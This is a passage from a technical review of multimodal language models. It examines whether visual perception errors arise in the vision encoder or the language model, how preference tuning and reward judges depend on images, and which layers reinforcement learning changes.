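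### Whether the language model loses visual detail

The evidence so far suggests that language models often have visual details that they don't use. There is less agreement on whether they also lose details. Fu and colleagues applied their direct readout to the visual tokens at every layer, for the three matching tasks and art style. Accuracy stayed roughly level through the connector and most of the language model. The main exception was the final layer, where the model built on DINOv2 lost much of its accuracy on object affordance and art style.

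By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that visual representations can degrade inside the language model. They trained linear probes to recognize bird species and 100 ImageNet categories from the visual tokens at each layer. In several models, the probes were clearly less accurate in the middle layers than at the input to the language model. In one model they followed through pretraining, probe accuracy fell as the model's score on GQA, a test of questions about images, rose.

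The two teams measured different things, which could account for much of the conflict.

| | Fu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching points, matching art style | Naming the species or category |
| Features | Separate patches, or correlations between features for art style | Average of all visual tokens |
| Readout | Fixed comparison, no training | Trained linear classifier |
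| Language model | Frozen in joint training, by the paper's account | Trained on images and text |

Averaging dilutes local details. If a window and its curtains take up 16 of the 256 visual tokens, they contribute only one sixteenth of the average. If the middle layers leave those 16 vectors unchanged but make the other 240 more variable, a probe on the average would do worse, while a readout from the window's tokens would be unaffected.

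Wang and colleagues did examine individual patches too. They compared the average similarity between patches of the same object with the average similarity between patches of different objects. The ratio of the two fell through the middle layers, which they describe as a blurring of the boundaries between objects. But this ratio can fall sharply without any loss of information. Take two patch vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $s$, and add to both the same vector of length 2, at right angles to each. Their similarity becomes

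$$s' = \frac{s + 4}{5}$$

If two patches of the same object start with a similarity of 0.8 and two patches of different objects start with 0.2, the similarities end at 0.96 and 0.84. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.14, but each patch's best match stays the same. The readout of Fu and colleagues only picks the best match, so its result would not change.

A shared shift like this can't explain the drop in the linear probes' accuracy, because a linear classifier can cancel it with its constant term, but a change in the form of the information might. In the same middle layers, Wang and colleagues needed more principal components to account for 95% of the variation in the averaged tokens. When variation is spread over more directions, a linear classifier generally needs more examples to find the useful ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the extra directions as room for language, gained by losing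 visual detail. But most of the detail may still be there in a form that is harder to recover with their probes.

The difference in training may also matter. If language training causes the decline, as the pretraining curves suggest, a language model that stayed frozen should show less of it. Running both readouts on the same model would be the most direct way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

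Even a real loss of information from the visual tokens doesn't have to cause errors, because the language model may already have copied what it needs into the text tokens, where probes on the visual tokens can't detect it. Wang and colleagues found that visual tokens in the deep layers decode to fragments such as "in", a full stop or a line break, which may mean the model no longer uses them. This agrees with *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, where Gemma 4 12B relied much less on the image positions in its later layers.

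To find out whether the decline does harm, Wang and colleagues trained models to resist it. They added a term to the usual language modeling loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\!\left(f(h_i^{(l)}),\, h_i^{(0)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is a visual token at the input, $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at the same position in a middle layer, and $f$ is a small network that predicts $h_i^{(0)}$ from $h_i^{(l)}$. The middle layers therefore have to keep enough information to reconstruct the input token.

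With Vicuna and a frozen CLIP encoder, scores rose on all nine benchmarks, mostly by a point or two. Probe results also improved. With Qwen2.5 and the same frozen encoder, however, three of the nine scores fell slightly. This suggests that loss of visual information inside the language model contributes modestly to some errors in some models. The scores could also have risen because the extra term improved how the model uses its visual tokens.

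### The case for blaming the encoder

The most influential argument that visual errors start in the encoder came from Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They searched for pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP features (cosine similarity above 0.95) but quite different DINOv2 features (similarity below 0.6). People could easily see the differences, such as which way an animal was facing. The team built the MMVP benchmark from 150 such pairs, with one question per image, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Leading models of the time did badly, and many researchers concluded that CLIP's weaknesses carried over to the models built on it.

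CLIP may still encode the difference between two images whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.95. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are 18 degrees apart, at a distance of 0.32. A linear probe or a language model could detect the difference if it is consistent across images. The search also used one summary vector per image, whereas a composite model usually receives a vector for every patch.

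Composite models can outperform CLIP while using CLIP's own encoder. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*, Li, Koh and Du (2025) tested CLIP and generative models with the same encoder weights on questions about spatial relations and fine details. The generative models were much more accurate on many of the tasks. CLIP chooses an answer by comparing its summary vector for the image with a vector for each caption. The researchers attribute the generative models' advantage to several design choices, including access to the vectors for individual image patches and the ability to weight them according to the question. In these cases CLIP failed to use details that its encoder had captured.

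The experiments by Wang and colleagues include a useful comparison on MMVP. The table gives results for their baseline models, which were trained without the extra loss term. Random guessing would get about 25% of pairs right.

| Language model | Encoder | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | CLIP, frozen | 20.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | SigLIP 2, frozen | 35.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | SigLIP 2, trained | 41.3% |
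| Qwen2.5-7B | CLIP, frozen | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CLIP, trained | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SigLIP 2, trained | 46.0% |

With Vicuna as the language model, replacing the CLIP encoder with SigLIP 2 added 15 points, though SigLIP 2 also received slightly larger images. Replacing Vicuna while keeping the same frozen CLIP encoder added 17 points. So even though the benchmark consists of image pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them, not all of Vicuna's failures were due to details missing from CLIP's output.

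One version of the extra loss term gives stronger evidence for the same point. When the middle layers were trained to predict the encoder's output instead of the connector's, Vicuna with frozen CLIP improved from 20.0% to 32.7%, getting 19 more of the 150 pairs right. Its scores fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks in that comparison.

Language models can also make up for weak features. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models built on CLIP. They switched off parts of self-attention, which lets the vectors for different patches share information. CLIP's features normally gave the language model semantic information it could use directly, but when the patches shared less information, the language model made up for much of the deficit. So a probe that fails on single patches doesn't prove that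 the features as a whole lack the detail, because the language model may be able to assemble it from several patches. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the encoder represented the image well.

Visual errors can still start in the encoder. On object affordance, the best readout that Fu and colleagues found was right only 41% of the time, and they note that people consistently beat vision models at judging 3D shape. No language model can restore a detail that is too small for the encoder's resolution. The encoder gains from DPO described earlier also suggest that encoders have room to improve.

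Newer tests confirm that the weakness persists but provide less evidence about its source. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions that people find easy, on skills from reading text to following objects. The visual evidence for each question was checked and ambiguous questions were removed, so that mistakes would reflect perception more than misunderstanding. Current models have consistent weaknesses on it. *HumanSightBench* also notes that most benchmarks mix perception with language, prior knowledge and reasoning. Careful questions reduce this mixing, but any score based on answers still tests the encoder and the language model together.

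### Answers from memory

A model can also give an answer it learned from text or similar images, regardless of what the picture shows. Optical illusions are a convenient test because their standard answers appear all over the internet. For example, a familiar illusion might show two lines of equal length that look unequal. If someone edits the image so that one line really is longer, a model that repeats the standard answer, that the lines are equal, will be wrong.

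*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) used changes of this kind and found that many models gave the same response after the visual evidence had changed. Their accuracy on the original illusions had overstated how well they could see. The paper lists possible causes, including strong language priors, low resolution and training that never rewards a model for changing its answer when the image changes.

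Only some of these causes lie in the language model. If the edit is too small for the encoder to register, the language model never receives the detail, and the usual answer is a reasonable guess. If the features for the original and edited images are clearly different, the language model receives the detail but doesn't use it. A probe trained to distinguish the two versions could help separate these cases. The blank-image results from Fu and colleagues point to the language model, since the encoders captured much of the information the tasks required, but the answers still followed the usual pattern of letters.

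### What "visual perception error" means in a current benchmark

The frontier models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than the models in most of these experiments, and a large share of their remaining mistakes involve images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

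For each model and each question that it got wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 read one incorrect response along with the question, the image and the correct answer, then assigned a cause. It had no access to the internal states of the model that made the mistake, so its labels don't establish that the encoders are at fault.

One of the questions asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and the correct answer is four. If a model answers five, the steam from one mug may be missing from the encoder's features, or the language model may have lost that information, or kept it and miscounted. A judge would reasonably call the answer a perception error in all three cases. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84% of the time and put the share of perception errors at 72%. This is good evidence that the label is consistent, but it doesn't show which component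 caused the error.

The 73% figure also depends on which questions are in the test. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models had got wrong, and 58% of the final set include an image. The figure therefore applies to questions already known to cause errors, not to everyday use.

On the same benchmark, extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the model's reliability score (the share of question families where it got every attempt right) fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision. This would be expected if visual details were missing, since reasoning can't restore them, but also if the details were available and reasoning in words did little to help the model use them.

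The variation between attempts, however, suggests that some visual errors start in the language model. Each model answered each question six times. Averaged over models and all types of question, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some attempts. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for visual questions alone. An encoder normally produces the same features every time it processes the same image, and the randomness enters when the language model samples its words. If a model answers a visual question correctly on four of six attempts, the features probably contain enough information to answer it, unless the correct answers were lucky guesses.

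When a model gets a question wrong every time, its encoder is more likely to have missed a detail in the image, especially if models from different companies fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. The image may contain something that current encoders don't capture, or the models may have learned to make the same mistake from similar training data. The models' developers could find out which by probing the encoder's features, but outside researchers can see only the answers.

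## How much of the preference signal depends on the image

Preference tuning can teach a language model to use a visual detail it has been ignoring, but only if the preferences depend on that detail. The better answer in a preference pair also tends to read better, so a model can often learn to favor it without using the image.

### Training with the images removed

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the preference signal depends on the image by training two versions of a model with DPO, one with images and one with every image removed. The model was Bunny-v1.0-3B, which joins a SigLIP encoder to the language model Phi-2, and the training data was 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of answers from 12 multimodal models. The version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions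 that test whether a model describes things the image doesn't show. GPT-4 scores each answer from zero to six.

DPO with images hardly helped either. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered the share of hallucinated answers from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised that share from 57% to 65%. The control therefore shows that images added nothing measurable to a small gain, not that DPO can't learn from images. Any improvement in the control must have come from the language model, because neither the encoder nor the connector takes part in training when the input has no image.

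*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect for SFT. Training on text alone corrected some wrong answers to questions designed to test perception, which the paper attributes to better reasoning habits.

### How wording can settle a preference

A person needs the photograph to choose between "floral" and "white" curtains. But if the preferred answers in a dataset are usually the more specific ones, a model can pick "floral" just because it is more specific.

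DPO's loss treats both routes alike. We can split the change in the log-probability gap, which determines $m$, into a part that is the same for every image and a part that depends on this image:

$$m = \beta\,\bigl(\Delta_{\text{wording}} + \Delta_{\text{image}}(x)\bigr)$$

Only the sum affects the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a rise of 30 in the wording part, spread over a long answer, gives $m = 3$. By then the gradient is only about a tenth as strong as at the start, so the pair has little left to teach about the image. (As explained earlier, a preference that doesn't depend on the image also sends no gradient to the encoder.)

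Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how well a reward model can predict preferences from the text alone. They trained InternVL2-8B as a reward model on three preference datasets, with and without the images. The table gives its accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new pairs from the same dataset.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
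| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without | Without | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

On POVID, a reward model that never received an image was almost always right. POVID creates its rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often have nothing to do with the question, so the model can detect them without the image. Answer length is another clue, but accuracy stayed high after the lengths were balanced. The 85.4% in the VLFeedback column helps explain the mDPO control, because VLFeedback comes from the same group as the Silkie pairs.

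These patterns don't carry over to other datasets. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. On those two, they were 39.5 percentage points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may be harder, but such a wide gap suggests the models relied largely on wording even when they had the images.

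Li and colleagues reduced this reliance by training a text-only model alongside the main one and weighting each pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}$$

where $L$ is the main model's loss on the pair and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's. If the losses are 0.3 and 0.05, wording nearly settles the pair and its weight is 0.14. If they are 0.5 and 1.5, the weight is 0.75. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

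The reweighting also made the reward models more useful for selecting answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. Without selection, the score on MM-Vet was 43.4. An ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, but with the reweighted version the score was 44.5.

### Preferences between images

Reweighting keeps the same pairs and changes how much each one counts. mDPO adds a different kind of pair, with one answer and two images. The model learns that the chosen answer $y^c$ should be more probable with the original image $x$ than with a rejected image $x^r$, here a random crop of less than 20% of the original:

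$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c\mid x^r,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x^r,q)}\right)$$

The answer is the same on both sides of the comparison, so any change that raises its probability equally for both images cancels out. The model can reduce this loss only by responding differently to the two images.

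The second addition is an anchor. As the first section showed, DPO lets the chosen answer become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Wang and colleagues saw this happen often, and added a term that depends on the chosen answer alone:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x,q)} - \delta\right)$$

mDPO sets $\delta = 0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this loss is 0.74 if the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 1, and 0.60 if it has risen by 2. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss and these two terms.

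The table gives results for Bunny. Object HalBench measures how often descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image preference | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image preference raises the MMHalBench score more when the anchor is used, adding 0.60 with it and 0.22 without it. One plausible reason is that the image loss is also a difference, so the model can reduce it while making the answer less probable with both images, which the anchor discourages.

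About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, those with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the improvement partly reflects more cautious descriptions. The share of hallucinated responses fell from 58.9% to 37.7%, but the share of real objects the model mentioned also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%.

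The benefit was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose MMHalBench score rose from 2.19 before tuning to 2.39 with mDPO. Another group tested mDPO on the same model for the Re-Align paper. Its accuracy on POPE, a test of recognizing whether particular objects are present, stayed within 0.1 points of the untuned model's.

### Choosing a better rejected image

A model can often detect that an image has been cropped or had noise added without identifying what it shows. It could then reduce the image loss by making detailed answers less probable for any image that looks damaged. The choice of rejected image therefore matters, and it is the main difference between mDPO and two later methods.

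Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, used a noisy copy of the original. They also made the text preference more detailed, with one term that gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two answers and another that works token by token:

$$L_{\text{CHiP}} = L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{segment}} + \gamma L_{\text{token}}$$

For LLaVA-1.6, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects was 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Removing the image term from CHiP raised the share to 9.2%, but adding that term to plain DPO lowered it only to 9.8%. As with mDPO, the image term reduced invented objects much more when combined with the method's other additions to DPO than when used alone.

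The team also tried other rejected images. A crop gave 5.8%, a rotated copy 7.8%, a black image 9.4% and an unrelated photograph 10.9%. The black image and the unrelated photograph were no better than leaving out the image term, presumably because the model can distinguish them from the original without using any of the details.

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a real photograph of a similar scene. A stronger model writes the chosen answer, and the words that describe objects, attributes and relationships are then blanked out. The model in training fills in the blanks given the similar photograph, which produces a rejected answer with plausible mistakes. The photograph also serves as $x^r$ in an image loss of the same form as mDPO's.

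Using a similar real photograph removes the clue of visible damage, but the chosen answer may also fit that photograph. If both rooms have curtains, "Yes, there are curtains" is true of both, yet the loss makes it less probable for the second. Xing and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well images matched a caption of the original. The average similarity was 0.278 for the original, 0.238 for the retrieved image and 0.069 for a random one. They also used CLIP, the model's own encoder, to choose the similar images. If two photographs have identical features under a frozen encoder, the two halves of the image loss are identical, so the loss stays at $\log 2$ and provides no gradient. Retrieval can therefore favor pairs whose differences barely affect the encoder's features.

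In their ablation, the image term modestly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ScienceQA and 0.3 on TextVQA, and changed by between −0.1 and 0.5 on the three versions of POPE. The paper also gives results for image-term weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but all five scores are identical to two decimal places at all three weights. Separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so those rows probably contain a copying error and are weak evidence of how the weight affects accuracy.

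### Which weights these methods change

| Method | Rejected image | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Small crop | Low-rank adapters, with the encoder frozen, by CHiP's account |
| CHiP | Noisy copy | Connector and language model in the main experiments |
| Re-Align | Similar photograph | Connector and low-rank adapters on "all" target modules; the paper doesn't specify whether these include the encoder |

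CHiP therefore greatly reduced invented objects while the encoder was frozen. The image preference must have changed how the connector and language model used features the encoder already produced.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the training with the encoder unfrozen. (The table's caption swaps the two settings, but the text and main results make clear which is which.) With plain DPO, the rate of invented objects fell slightly, from 11.0% to 10.1%. With CHiP, it rose from 4.9% to 5.3%, and the rate of hallucinated answers on MMHalBench rose from 39.6% to 43.8%, a difference of about four answers. These differences are too small to show whether encoders should be frozen. They also don't conflict with the gains that Song and colleagues found in tuned encoders, since neither CHiP benchmark tests the encoder alone.

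A preference can also depend on the image and teach the model to trust it less. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs that ranked the factual answer above one that followed misleading evidence in an image. The model then followed misleading images less, but its balance between image and text depended on which came first in the input. With one order it still favored the image, though slightly less than before, and with the other it favored the text even more strongly.

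### Medical images

Medicine is a hard test because a single visual detail, such as which lung has a lesion, can decide the diagnosis. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forms of DPO with SFT on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Some forms of DPO change only the rejected answer, some only the rejected image, and some both.

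For LLaVA-Med, average accuracy on three sets of medical questions was 38.7% before tuning, 41.0% after SFT and 42.0% after the best form of DPO. An adapted version of mDPO reached 41.9%. HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 50.9% with mDPO, one point lower than with SFT. Much of the benefit of DPO could therefore come from further training on medical data.

Two evaluators with medical training checked 40 image captions and 40 radiology reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. The original model seriously misread the image in 82.5% of captions. A text-only form of DPO lowered this to 50%, but minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%, so the share of captions without visual errors rose only from 10% to 20%. In reports, that share rose from 2.5% to 5%.

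Some errors became more common with this form of DPO. The number of captions that named the wrong body part rose from 6 to 11 out of 40, and the number of reports that located a finding too vaguely, such as in "the right lung" instead of its lower lobe, rose from 9 to 22. These increases may partly reflect progress, since an answer that gets the type of scan wrong leaves less room for finer mistakes. SFT produced similar increases.

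Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 pairs around four kinds of misreading: the type of scan, the side or other position, the body part, and the precise location. GPT-4o changed only the relevant word in the good answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone. For the rejected image, the team looked for a scan that differed in the same respect. Accuracy rose to 45.6%, 3.6 percentage points above the best earlier form of DPO. The largest gains were on questions about the type of scan and the precise location.

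The image preference did not improve accuracy here, which was 45.5% with text pairs alone, 45.6% with image pairs alone and 45.4% with both. When two answers differ by one word and only the image shows which is right, ordinary DPO already has to use the image. That suggests better text pairs can largely replace a separate image loss, though a control without images would show whether the wording alone still reveals the preferred answer in some pairs. The evaluators did not assess the new models, so it is also unclear how far the gain extends to captions and reports.

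### What the judge can see

The preference labels discussed so far come from people or from how researchers built the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the score often comes from another composite model with its own encoder. Let $R(E_J(x), q, y)$ be this judge's score for answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $x$, where $E_J$ is the judge's encoder. If a room with floral curtains and a room with plain ones have the same features under $E_J$, any given answer to the same question gets the same score for both rooms. If the judge gives "floral" a high score for one room, it also does so for the other, and the model being trained may learn to ignore a difference that the model's own encoder captures.

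If a judge shares an encoder with the model it evaluates, it also shares that model's blind spots and can't correct the mistakes they cause. Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, which also generated the candidate answers. Qwen3-VL's encoder, by contrast, has a different origin from that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of its judges. No published experiment seems to have changed only the judge's encoder to measure how much this matters. A reference answer reduces the judge's dependence on the image, because the judge can then compare two texts.

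Judges make mistakes about plainly visible facts. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. In the last frame the robot still held the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt five out of five.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, suggested that perception was judges' main weakness, but its selection of pairs exaggerates the gap between perception and reasoning. Judges picked the wrong answer in more than 67% of pairs that depended on whether an object was present or what it was, compared with 41.8% of reasoning pairs. Guessing would be wrong only half the time, but the benchmark kept only those perception pairs that four small models consistently misjudged, and did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. *VLRMBench* (2025) also has separate data for hallucination and mathematical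 reasoning, but a judge could score low on the hallucination data by either missing a detail or ignoring it.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They changed one visual detail, such as a color or a count, in a correct answer and asked a judge to compare the two versions. When the judge did not prefer the correct version, they asked it about the detail directly.

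| Judge | Misread the detail | Read it correctly but misjudged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after their training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In more than half of the errors, the judge could answer the direct question but failed to apply the answer. A better encoder would have helped with at most 46% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors, and probably fewer, since a language model can get a direct question wrong even when the encoder's features are good. The judges did better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, because they could reject it on the text alone.

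The training behind the last row used GRPO on about 3,000 examples. Each example had a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with both visual and reasoning errors. The judge received more reward the closer it came to ranking them in that order. Both kinds of error fell. But on a broader comparison with human preferences, training on these examples was only slightly more accurate than training on ordinary preference pairs with the same kind of reward (64.4% against 64.1%). A generative model wrote the altered answers, so the trained judge may have learned to recognize that model's wording, as the reward models did with POVID.

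### Rewarding perception separately

A rule that checks only the final answer avoids the judge's encoder, but gives no separate credit for reading the image correctly. *Perception-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with this kind of rule did not significantly change perception in two models. However, the test used only 50 problems, too few to rule out an improvement. For Qwen2-VL-7B, perception differed before and after training on only six problems. Five of those six differences were in the same direction, which still gives a p-value of 0.22.

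*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67% of the errors it examined to perception, and adds a term to GRPO that rewards the model for responding differently when part of the image is masked. This resembles mDPO's image preference, except that mDPO specifies which answer should become more probable with the real image. The GRPO term rewards any difference, so the rest of the objective has to make the answers correct.

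*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) describes a more direct test. The model writes down the visual facts it finds, and a second model tries to answer the question from those facts without the image. The first model receives a perception reward based on whether the second answers correctly. This rewards the first model for the visual facts it reports, even if its own reasoning later goes wrong. The test works best when words can capture the relevant details, which is harder for images such as mazes.

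## Which layers reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning usually raises a composite model's scores on visual reasoning problems, such as calculating an angle from a diagram. The gain could come from better perception, better reasoning, or better use of what the model perceives, and each might involve different layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to locate the change in models based on Qwen2.5-VL. They conclude that the change is mainly in the middle and late layers of the language model and that the gains depend on those layers. Their evidence for this dependence is weak, because most of the gain remained when they kept the late layers fixed.

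The study examined three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual. Each starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the developers released checkpoints from both stages.

### Three scores

The team measured three abilities separately, each on its own set of questions.

| Score | Questions | The model succeeds if it answers correctly |
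|---|---|---|
| Vision | General questions about images, from MathVista | with the image, but not with a black image |
| Vision-to-reasoning | Mathematics questions about images, from MathVista | with the image, and also with a black image plus a written description |
| Reasoning | Text-only mathematics, from MATH-500 | from the text |

The scores show less than their names suggest. For example, the vision score can fall even if perception stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those correctly with a black image too. Its vision score is the difference, 40. If training improves its guessing, it might answer 62 correctly with the image and 27 of those with a black image, which lowers the score to 35.

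The vision-to-reasoning score can rise through better reasoning alone. If a model perceives what it needs in 70% of problems and can solve 40% of those, it scores about 28. If it learns to solve 50% of them, it scores 35, with no change in how it connects images to reasoning.

The paper doesn't give the number of questions used for each score. All the scores are whole numbers, although the 500 problems in MATH-500 would allow steps of 0.2 points. The team therefore either used 100 questions per score or rounded the results. With 100 questions, a score near 30 has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so many of the differences below could be due to chance.

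### Swapping visual tokens

Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where the language model uses visual information. They made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a printed word or the number of objects. They then ran the model on one image, replaced its visual tokens at a chosen layer with those from the other image, and recorded how often the answer changed.

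Object recognition changed mainly when early layers were swapped, and reading, counting and locating objects changed mainly when early or middle layers were swapped. To find which layers matter for reasoning, the team skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Skipping late layers caused the most errors.

The interpretation of the swap results depends on what the team swapped. The paper's appendix describes replacing the hidden states at one layer and letting the computation continue. A swap before the first layer is then equivalent to showing the model the other image, so early swaps should change the answer regardless of which layers do the visual processing. The effect fades once the text tokens have received the image information needed for the answer. xirui-li's *Frankenstein-Analysis*, the paper's code repository, instead describes swapping entries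 in the cache of keys and values, which later tokens attend to. If the swap affects only one layer's cache, it tests whether the answer depends on the information other tokens get from the image at that layer.

The contrast between early vision and late reasoning also comes from two different interventions. Skipping layers on the visual tasks too would have made the comparison fairer. All these tests used the original model, so they show where it used information before reinforcement learning, not what that training changed.

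### Comparing the weight updates

The team next measured how far training had moved each layer's weights. For both SFT and reinforcement learning, the largest changes were in the middle layers. The two differed more in the structure of the changes, which the team examined with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term in the update's singular value decomposition changes the layer's output along one direction, $u_i$, in response to one pattern in its input, $v_i$. An update with singular values 10, 1 and 1 acts mostly along one direction, while one with values 6, 6 and 5 is spread over three. In the middle and late layers, the singular values fell faster from largest to smallest for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so reinforcement learning's changes were concentrated in fewer directions.

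It isn't entirely clear which change the team measured. The published formula subtracts the "base" weights from the trained ones, and elsewhere the paper uses "base" for the model before SFT. If "base" means the same thing in the formula, the result includes the changes from SFT as well as those from reinforcement learning, which starts from the SFT checkpoint. Also, a large or concentrated update isn't necessarily the one that improves the answers.

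### Merging two checkpoints

Merging directly tests the effect of the changed layers. The 7-billion-parameter model's language component has 28 layers, which Li and colleagues divided into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27) blocks. Without further training, they built hybrids by taking some blocks from the SFT checkpoint and the rest from the reinforcement learning checkpoint.

The table gives each hybrid's change from the SFT checkpoint, averaged here over the three recipes.

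| Blocks taken from reinforcement learning | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1.3 | +4.0 | +6.0 |
| Middle | −2.0 | +4.3 | +1.0 |
| Late | 0.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| Early and middle | 0.0 | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Early and late | −0.7 | +2.0 | +4.7 |
| Middle and late | −3.3 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| All three | −1.3 | +5.7 | +3.0 |

The team emphasizes the hybrid with the middle and late blocks, the only one that improved both the vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores in all three recipes. But the hybrid with the early and middle blocks improved five of those six scores and left the sixth unchanged, and the two hybrids had similar averages. Based on these results, the late block seems no more important than the early one.

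Some individual results are also erratic, which the averages hide. With MMR1, transferring only the early block raised the reasoning score to 79, although the SFT checkpoint scored 60 and the reinforcement learning checkpoint 62. The early block can't simply have carried over an ability that neither checkpoint showed. The merge may have changed something incidental, such as how often the model finishes its answer in the expected format.

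The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether merging transfers the vision encoder. The main text says merging transfers any vision encoder and connector layers associated with the selected blocks, while the appendix describes copying only the chosen language layers and leaving everything else unchanged. If the encoder was transferred with the early block, the table shows only their combined effect.

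### Freezing one block during training

To test whether the later changes are necessary, Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with one block frozen at a time. A frozen block still processes every input, so this tests only whether its weights need to change.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
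| After, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| After, early block frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| After, middle block frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| After, late block frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

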